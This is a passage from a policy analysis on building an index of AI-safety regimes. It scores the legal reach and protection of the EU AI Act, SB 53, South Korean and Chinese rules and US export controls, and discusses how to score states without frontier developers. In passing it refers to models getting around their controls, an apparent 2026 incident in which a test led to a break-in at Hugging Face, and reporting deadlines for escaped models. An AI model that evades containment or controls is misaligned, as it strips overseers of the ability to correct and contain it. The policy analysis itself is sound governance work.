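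| Law | What connects a foreign developer to it | Main threshold | Strongest sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offers a model in the EU | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal from the market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Affects South Korea's market or users | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
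| California's SB 53 | Trains a frontier model, with no location given | 10²⁶ FLOP and, for most duties, $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Develops, deploys or operates a model at least partly in New York | Close to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 |
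| China's generative AI measures | Offers a service to the public in mainland China | None | Blocking the service | In force since August 2023 |
| US export controls | Uses chips or other items with American technology | Chip performance | Loss of access to chips, and prison for individuals | In force, with new rules in November 2026 |

South Korea's law looks similar to the EU's on paper. It covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent. Developers of the biggest models must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and be ready to respond to incidents. But the $20,000 fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, so such a company's compliance depends almost entirely on whether it wants to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

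California's SB 53 has much smaller fines than the AI Act but covers activity inside a laboratory more clearly. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk that covers their internal use of models and the chance that a model gets around its controls. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These duties don't depend on when a model goes on sale. The rules for reporting incidents are narrower, because the law's category for loss of control applies only if somebody dies or is injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face may therefore not count.

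New York's governor signed the RAISE Act together with an agreement to amend it, which brought it close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

China's *Interim Measures* for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to models that companies develop but don't offer there. Al-Maamari notes that the measures require content to reflect "Core Socialist Values" and providers to monitor it in real time, so much of their purpose is political. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can arrange to block it. The leading American developers don't officially offer their models in mainland China, so the measures barely affect them. China's laws therefore mostly bind its own developers.

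American export controls are the opposite case, because they strongly constrain foreign companies but contain very little about safety. They can work fast. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian chip deal in the week of the November announcement. Caputo describes an earlier January 2025 version, which sorted countries into three tiers, limited how many advanced chips most of them could import, and banned exports of closed model weights to American adversaries. The government abandoned that scheme a few months later, so foreign companies can't rely on the rules staying the same. Export controls determine who can get chips but don't require anyone to test a model or report an accident. They may even push a Chinese developer towards smugglers or data centres in states with weaker security.

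An index has to score a law's reach separately from its safety rules. Export controls would score high on reach and low on safety rules. South Korea's law would score higher on safety rules than on reach.

### Should the EU and American states have their own entries?

The EU should have one entry for legal reach. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the same in all 27 member states, and only the Commission enforces them. Giving each member full credit for binding OpenAI would count one law 27 times.

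Member states are better units than the EU for exposure shares because chips and developers are in particular countries, and the Act leaves policing and national security to national governments. An index can list France's exposure share under France and count the Act in France's regime score, since the Act is law there. To avoid double counting, any line for the EU's total exposure has to stay out of the world sum, as in the Paris Agreement.

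There is a good case for listing California separately. Of the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025, all but xAI have their headquarters there or belong to companies that do. For those four, SB 53 is a law of their home state, with courts and investigators nearby. If the index showed only federal law, readers would think these developers faced fewer binding rules than they do.

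But California can't conduct foreign policy or control exports, and Congress could override its law. President Trump has already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It makes more sense to count state laws within the American regime score and show them on separate lines underneath. Suppose that federal rules earn 30 points and California's law adds 20 for the developers it binds, which have 90% of American frontier activity (all invented figures). The American score is then

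30 + 0.9 × 20 = 48

New York's law would add much less than another 18 points, because it mostly requires the same things of the same companies. If Congress overrode both laws, the score would fall back to 30, and readers could see why from the separate lines.

### A formula for legal reach

To measure legal reach, an index can take each developer's share of the world's frontier activity, multiply it by the jurisdiction's leverage over that developer, and add up the results:

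legal reach = Σ (developer's frontier share × leverage over that developer)

Leverage runs from 0, where the jurisdiction has no power over the developer, to 1, where it can stop the developer's activity on its own. If leverage is 1 for every developer the law covers and 0 for every other developer, the formula gives the law's reach on paper. Using values in between gives its effective reach.

No one has measured leverage directly, so an index needs a scale that outsiders can check. This one is an illustration based on things that journalists and researchers can observe:

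| Leverage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The law doesn't apply to the developer |
| 0.25 | The law applies, but there is no sign that officials have used it on the developer |
| 0.5 | The developer has given officials information in response to a formal demand |
| 0.75 | The developer has changed a model, a test or a business plan because of the law |
| 1 | Officials can enter the premises or give orders to the managers |

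In an earlier example, American developers had 89% of the world's frontier use and Chinese developers had 11%. We assume that all of them offer models in the EU and South Korea, and that every American developer has answered the Commission as OpenAI and Anthropic did. No Chinese developer's reply is public, so the EU gets 0.25 for Chinese developers.

| Law | Leverage over American developers | Leverage over Chinese developers | Legal reach on paper | Effective legal reach |
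|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% | 47% |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 25% |
| China's generative AI measures | 0 | 1 | 11% | 11% |

The EU's effective reach is less than half of its reach on paper but far above its exposure share, which is zero in this example. If the planned investigations led every American developer to change how it contains models during tests, the EU's leverage over them would rise to 0.75 and its reach to about 69%. A court ruling that the Act doesn't cover such tests would lower both.

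The scale's equal steps are arbitrary, and a developer may answer letters promptly while ignoring every requirement that would cost it money. South Korea's figure of 25% seems generous for a law with fines of $20,000. If the two lower steps were worth 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.25 and 0.5, the EU's legal reach would be 28% and South Korea's 10%. An index that publishes a figure for legal reach should include the range of results that different step values produce.

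Legal reach also has to stay in a separate column, because adding it to exposure shares, or adding different jurisdictions' reach together, would count the same activity more than once. OpenAI's activity, for example, counts towards the American exposure share and towards the legal reach of the EU, South Korea and perhaps a dozen other jurisdictions.

### Avoiding double credit when two laws overlap

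A list of the countries whose laws bind a developer shows which governments could influence it, but not how much safer each law makes the world. Two laws often require the same thing. If both the host state and the EU require a developer to test its models for biological weapons knowledge, the developer may run the test once and send the report to both.

Let protection be the fraction of a developer's danger that laws remove, after allowing for leverage. For example, a law that would remove 80% of the danger if the developer fully obeyed it, with leverage of 0.75, gives a protection of 0.6. Now take a developer under two laws:

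- The host state's law alone would give a protection of 0.3.
- The foreign law alone would give 0.6.
- Both together give 0.6, because the foreign law already requires everything in the host's law.

If we credit each law with the protection it would provide alone, the credits add up to 0.9, but together the laws provide only 0.6. One way to divide the 0.6 fairly is to introduce the laws one at a time and average how much protection each one adds over every possible order. Game theorists call this average the law's Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley.

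| Order | Added by the host's law | Added by the foreign law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's law first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Foreign law first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The calculation is shorter when one law contains the other. Both laws provide the first 0.3, so each gets 0.15. Only the foreign law provides the other 0.3, so it gets all of that.

If the laws worked independently, each removing its own fraction of whatever danger the other left, their combined protection would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.72. The same averaging would give the host's law a credit of 0.21 and the foreign law 0.51. The credits add up to the combined protection however much the laws overlap.

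To include this in the world total, suppose the developer has 50% of the world's frontier activity, which counts as 50 units of risk. The host's law alone would leave 35 units uncontrolled, while both laws together leave 20. The foreign law gets credit for 22.5 of the 30 units removed, and the host's law gets credit for 7.5. The index counts the developer's activity once, in the host state's exposure share, and divides only the credit for controlling it.

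This method also stops governments from gaining credit by copying each other. If ten jurisdictions pass identical laws that each give a protection of 0.6, simple addition would credit them with removing 600% of the danger. Averaging over the orders gives each jurisdiction 0.06.

The main difficulty is estimating how much protection each combination of laws provides. Two laws require three estimates, one for each law alone and one for both together, but five laws require 31, and experts would largely be guessing. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be more practical. For incident reporting, for example, the index could give credit for the strictest rule that a regulator can actually enforce on the developer, and split that credit among the laws that contain it.

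Averaging can also give too much credit to a law that came late. If the foreign law was already in force, the host's law in the example changed nothing when it passed, yet it gets 0.15. It deserves some of that credit because it insures against the developer leaving the foreign market. If the chance of that is one in five, the expected protection is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 without the host's law and 0.54 with it. The host's law therefore adds 0.06 on average, even though it adds nothing while the developer stays.

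### Should only host states count?

A simpler approach would be to ignore foreign laws and judge each developer by the laws of its host state. The host has powers that no foreign regulator can match, such as searching the developer's offices and arresting its managers, and these powers don't depend on how much the developer sells there. The protection foreign laws provide can disappear within a day if the developer leaves the market or the foreign government backs down in a trade dispute. Counting foreign laws could also give the host too favorable a score, because the developers on its territory would look well controlled thanks to a law it might even be lobbying against.

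The 2026 incidents give this view some support. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the Commission was still assessing written replies in early December, which would be too slow in an emergency. Only someone with authority on the spot could have shut down the test while it was running. But it was the Commission that had a law requiring developers to report serious incidents and could demand an explanation under threat of a fine. A host-only index would leave out these powers, which would make the world look less well governed than it is and give the EU no credit for staffing the AI Office properly.

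Keeping foreign laws out of the host's regime score would answer the objection about letting hosts off. In the example, the host would still have a score of 30 and a control gap of 70, however good the foreign law was. The foreign law would appear only in its own column and in the world total. Publishing that total with and without foreign laws would show how much of the world's protection depends on companies continuing to sell in places that regulate them. For the developer in the example, the total would include 20 units with foreign laws and 35 without.

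For now, the difference between the two totals should probably be small. The EU has shown that it can obtain answers, but answers alone do little to reduce the danger. The scorers should give the AI Act more credit for protection once a developer has tightened a test environment, delayed a release or fixed a security flaw because the Commission required it.

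## How should states with no frontier developer be scored?

Unlike the EU, most states have neither a frontier developer of their own nor a market that foreign developers want. An index still needs an entry for these states under its questions about frontier developers, and in the example below the choice of entry changes a state's regime score by 40 points.

### Four ways to score a missing developer

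Suppose an index's regime score has four parts: rules on frontier developers (40 points), security of data centres and stored model weights (20), readiness for misuse (20) and government testing of AI models (20). State N has no frontier developer and no relevant law, but its good testing institute earns 18 points. The table shows N's score under four ways of treating the 40 points for developers, and how that score changes if N passes a strong law worth 32 of those points or if a developer arrives while there is still no law.

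| Treatment | Score now | After a strong law | After a developer arrives, with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 18 | 50 | 18 |
| Full marks | 58 | 58 | 18 |
| Not applicable, other parts rescaled | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Shorter list in a separate table | 22.5 | 38.5 | 18, in the main table |

The shorter list gives 25 points to data centres, 30 to misuse, 25 to testing and 20 to having a law ready in case a developer arrives.

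Giving full marks to a state with no frontier developer is the hardest option to defend. The state would get 40 points for controlling companies it doesn't have, and would lose them all as soon as one moved in, even though its laws hadn't changed. Until then, its government would also gain no points by passing a law.

Rescaling is a guess, even though it looks neutral. It assumes that N would earn the same 30% on developers that it earned on everything else (18 of 60 points). The result also depends heavily on which categories the index-maker leaves out. If N has so few chips that data centre security seems not to apply either, leaving that out raises its score to 45. If the index-maker also leaves out readiness for misuse, only the testing institute remains and N scores 90.

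Scores can look odd when they are rescaled. Hiroshima Prefecture's *Country-by-Country Evaluation* (2026), a yearly assessment of nuclear policy, scores disarmament out of 109 points for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but out of 48 for most states without nuclear weapons, which have no warheads to dismantle. When these scores are converted to percentages, France gets 24.3% and Syria 5.2%, although France has nuclear weapons and Syria has none. Syria scores low because it has done little on treaties, votes and statements. The evaluation also has a question only for states without nuclear weapons, which lose 3 points if they rely on an ally's weapons for protection and 5 if they also take part in sharing them. An AI index could similarly ask states without a developer about the foreign models they host.

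A zero for laws is accurate because N has no law and could pass one. The exposure share already accounts for the missing developer. If N has 0.09% of the world's frontier activity, its contribution is only 0.07 with a score of 18. Full marks for laws would cut that to 0.04, which would credit N twice for having no developer.

A zero is unfair on questions about practice. For example, a state with no frontier developer can't earn points for how many developers its regulator inspected last year. The index-maker should therefore separate laws from practice, score every state on its laws, and use "not applicable" only for practice questions in states with no developer to inspect.

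Unanswered questions are a separate case. In one of its comparisons, the SDG Transformation Center, which tracks progress on the United Nations' development goals, leaves out any country that lacks data for more than two indicators. That would be a poor rule for AI, since a secretive government could escape the index by publishing nothing. It would be better to print a range. If researchers can't find out whether N is ready for misuse, its score under the zero rule is somewhere from 18 to 38.

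### Nuclear material and income tax

Two indices in other fields handle this problem in opposite ways. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has scored states with little or no weapons-usable material on fewer categories since its first nuclear security index in 2012. In that edition, NTI scored 144 such states on three categories instead of five.

The 2026 edition keeps the split. NTI ranks 22 countries that hold at least a kilogram of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and puts 153 other countries and Taiwan in a separate table. It grades the 22 on how much material they have, how well they protect it, what international commitments they have made, how they carry those out at home, and wider conditions such as corruption and armed conflict. The separate table leaves out the amount of material, the protection measures and some narrower questions, such as whether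 the country has an independent nuclear regulator. A third ranking covers 47 countries and Taiwan with reactors or other sites that somebody could sabotage, so a country can appear in two tables.

NTI sets separate category weights for countries without material instead of rescaling the weights it uses for countries with material. According to NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023), the three categories shared by both groups counted for 19%, 19% and 16% of the score in countries with material. Rescaling would have turned these into about 35%, 35% and 30%. NTI, advised by a panel of experts, used 45%, 30% and 25%, which gives international commitments more weight in countries without material.

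The split suits nuclear material because a country without any has nothing to steal, and building up a stockpile takes years. Such a country could still be used to hide or transport material, and the shorter list covers those risks. Leaving the main ranking is also an achievement, which ten countries managed between 2012 and 2018 by removing all or most of their material.

Nuclear material is about as concentrated as AI computing power. Russia and the United States hold 79% of it (NTI, 2026), while the United States and China have about 82% of the AI chips. NTI lowers a country's own score for holding more material, but it does not weight countries by their stockpiles.

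The Financial Secrecy Index takes the opposite approach. When a rule is "not applicable" because a state has no income tax, the index gives that state the worst mark on at least some indicators. This suits an index of secrecy jurisdictions, which Tax Justice Network defines as places that help people escape the laws of *other* places. A state without an income tax may not need tax rules for itself, but foreigners may move their money there for that reason, and rescaling would hide what attracts them.

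AI partly resembles both cases. Lacking a frontier developer is mostly a matter of circumstance, like lacking plutonium, so it's reasonable to compare such states with one another. But a state chooses whether to have a law, as it chooses whether to tax income, and a developer can rent chips abroad far faster than a government can build a stockpile. The tax comparison is weaker in one respect, because people have used tax havens for decades, while there is little evidence so far of frontier developers moving to avoid safety rules. On balance, an AI index should copy NTI's separate table but give a zero for a missing law, as the table above does for N.

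### Which states belong in the separate table?

Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan fairly clearly belong among the states with no frontier developer. None of them has a company among the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, and none seems to appear in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025. South Korea has no company among the nine either, but it had five notable models in the Stanford count, more than any country except the United States and China. France belongs in the main table because of Mistral.

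The United Kingdom should also be in the main table, even if the index counts Google DeepMind's computing power under the United States, because the UK's rules on developers apply to DeepMind's staff in London.

NTI includes a country in its main ranking if it has at least one kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material, although a bomb takes roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. An AI index could also set its threshold below the danger level, for example at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, where the EU's strictest duties begin. A borderline case like South Korea would then join the main table if any of its companies had trained a model with that much compute.

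### What each kind of state can control

States without a developer still control very different things, and a fair index would test each of them on what it controls.

| What the state has | Examples | Duties to test |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips or chip tools | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Export licences, checks on buyers, records of where chips end up |
| Foreign-run data centres | Malaysia, Norway, the United Arab Emirates | Conditions on hosting, security of stored model weights, incident reporting |
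| A strong testing institute | Singapore, Japan | Access to unreleased models, published results, help for other governments |
| None of these | Most states | Readiness for misuse, a contact point for incidents, checks on goods in transit |

The categories overlap. Japan makes chipmaking tools and has a testing institute, so both sets of duties should apply to it. The duties in the last row apply to every state, since people in any country might misuse a model.

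Export licensing matters most for countries that make chips and chipmaking tools. One Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply other tools and materials.

The Hiroshima evaluation has a scale for nuclear export controls that an AI index could adapt. Hiroshima Prefecture gives up to 3 points for the control system itself, with top marks for one that includes a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials stop unlisted goods that might end up in a weapon. It then adds up to 2 points for consistent enforcement or deducts up to 2 for poor enforcement. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all get the maximum of 5. A separate item, worth up to 2 points, covers whether a country supplies nuclear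 goods only to states that accept wider international inspections. Japan and the Netherlands get 1 point for this, and South Korea gets none.

The equivalent question for Taiwan is whether it licenses chip exports only to countries that protect their data centres against theft. A state that blocked every shipment to China would still deserve no points on this question if it sold the chips to other buyers without safety conditions.

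Supply-chain power also needs its own column. An AI chip may depend on a Dutch machine, a Taiwanese factory and Korean memory, so all three countries could claim power over most of the world's AI chips. The index can list each country's share next to its legal reach, but adding the shares together would count the same chips three times.

For states that host foreign-run data centres, NTI has a helpful accounting rule. When material belongs to one country but is in another, NTI counts it for the country where it is. An AI index can treat custody of model weights in the same way, and ask hosts a few yes-or-no questions:

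- Does an operator have to tell the government who its largest customers are?
- Does it have to report, in confidence, when it stores a restricted frontier model?
- Can officials inspect the site and order a shutdown in an emergency?
- Is there a deadline for reporting a break-in or an escaped model?

Many governments do not require such things. NTI (2026) found that only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious behaviour, and only 12 require a cybersecurity assessment every year. Guards and outside responders such as the police hold joint exercises in 33 of them, but only 21 do this annually.

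Some countries that host data centres have little bargaining power with the operators. Richardson and colleagues examined investment they could link to American or Chinese operators. All of it came from American companies in 26 countries and from Chinese companies in eight, while only five countries had both. A government that depends on one foreign operator may worry that strict conditions would send the next data centre to a neighbour. Neighbouring hosts could avoid this by agreeing on the same conditions, and an index could give them credit for doing so.

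A testing institute's usefulness depends on its access to models. Even the European Commission needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it has a much bigger market behind it than Singapore does. Scorers should therefore check whether an institute has a legal right to test models or relies on developers' goodwill. They should also read its founding documents; doing so would have kept Argentina's police unit off the list in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. NTI moved in a similar direction in 2026, when it began giving credit for institutions that support regulators, including centres for nuclear security and for cybersecurity research.

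In states with none of these assets, the relevant laws may be hard to find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that a quarter of the laws and other instruments it surveyed govern a single sector. Where there is no general AI law, rules on finance, courts, online safety or government purchasing govern AI instead, and researchers who search only for an "AI act" will miss them. But most of these rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, and a guideline on AI in courtrooms should earn a state no points for readiness against pathogens. To score readiness for catastrophic risk, the index should consider whether laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, whether the police can investigate AI-assisted cyberattacks, and whether hospitals and power companies have emergency plans.

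### Certifying states and restricting trade

A low score may embarrass a government, but it carries no direct penalty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger system. States would set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian frontier AI. Each state's regulator would apply the standards to companies, and the organisation would audit the states and certify those that passed.

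Member states would penalise uncertified states by banning imports of any goods they made with the help of AI, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. Governments are often tempted to leave sanctions to others, so Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified state would then risk losing its own certificate.

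The proposal borrows from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency does not ban anyone, but the US aviation regulator can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the international standards. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail audits. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, also checks whether officials carry out the laws on the books, and an AI index should do the same.

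Trager and colleagues offer some reasons for states to join. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn a developer's secrets. Poorer states could have the organisation monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties much more likely to achieve their aims when they include trade measures.

AI would be harder to police than aviation, however. Officials can stop a plane when it lands, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and a customs officer can't tell whether a model in an uncertified state helped to design a car part. Export controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical goods with few suppliers, but such controls would need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to take part. Even perfect controls wouldn't stop a group from running a stolen model on about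 40 chips.

The biggest difficulty would arise if the United States failed certification, because other members would have to give up most of the world's leading AI models, and few would be willing to. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states may want extra influence before they join, such as permanent seats or votes weighted by the size of their economies. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Such concessions might bring the United States and China in, but would also make it harder to refuse either country a certificate.

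More than three years later, no such organisation exists. Trager, Kreps and Harack summarised the plan for a wider audience in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, and one of them presented it again in March 2024. Trager has since also argued, with Caputo, Belfield and colleagues in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), that a British law on frontier AI must have international scope because developers are scattered around the world. Britain still has no such law. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles to come first.

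Parts of the trade proposal already exist in separate policies. The EU bases access to its market on each developer's conduct, and the United States bases access to chips largely on the buyer's nationality and the risk of smuggling. Neither policy depends on how well the buyer's own government regulates AI, which was the proposal's central condition. If states ever want to certify one another, regime scores could supply some of the evidence. The index should still publish full scores, because governments that need only a pass have little reason to improve beyond it.

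### Is it worth scoring a state with almost no exposure?

If N's exposure share is 0.09%, the strong law in the first example raises its regime score by 32 points but lowers the world total by only 0.03. A critic could fairly ask why researchers should spend weeks on N's laws when a one-point improvement in the United States would lower the total 25 times as much.

The best answer is that a small state's exposure share can grow, as noted earlier. If 5% of the world's frontier activity moved to N, the law would be worth 1.6 points, more than 50 times its value today. Even a 2% chance of such a move gives an expected benefit about as large as the law's present effect.

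Legislating early might also discourage developers from moving to N, because it makes N less attractive to those seeking weak regulation. If they instead stay in a state with a control gap of 40, their activity adds only 2 points there, about half of the 4.1 it would add in N without the law. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists a possible regulatory "race to the bottom" among the reasons for international rules.

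Timing strengthens the case, because a developer can rent enough chips for a very large training run long before most legislatures could respond. A law is probably also easier to pass before a developer arrives, when no local company will lobby against it or threaten to move jobs elsewhere.

Nobody knows how likely developers are to move to get weaker safety rules. Chinese companies went to Southeast Asia for chips rather than for weaker rules. California's largest frontier developers are still there nearly a year after its safety law took effect, although that law is mild and may not have given them much reason to leave. If such moves are very rare, the developer rules of a state with no frontier developer should count for little in its score, though its readiness to deal with AI misuse would still matter.

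A law written before a state has a frontier developer can also fit badly when one arrives. Of the 17 middle-power jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI in their rules, 15 do so by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. A number makes it clear when a developer's duties begin, but it goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Scorers could therefore check whether a state's law applies automatically to any developer above a stated level, whether officials can change that level without new legislation, and which agency would be in charge.

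A state can also gain points easily by passing a law that binds nobody. N's government could quickly copy South Korea's act and never hire anyone to enforce it. The shorter list therefore gives only 20 points for having a law ready, and the index could hold back half of those until N has named a regulator and given it a budget.
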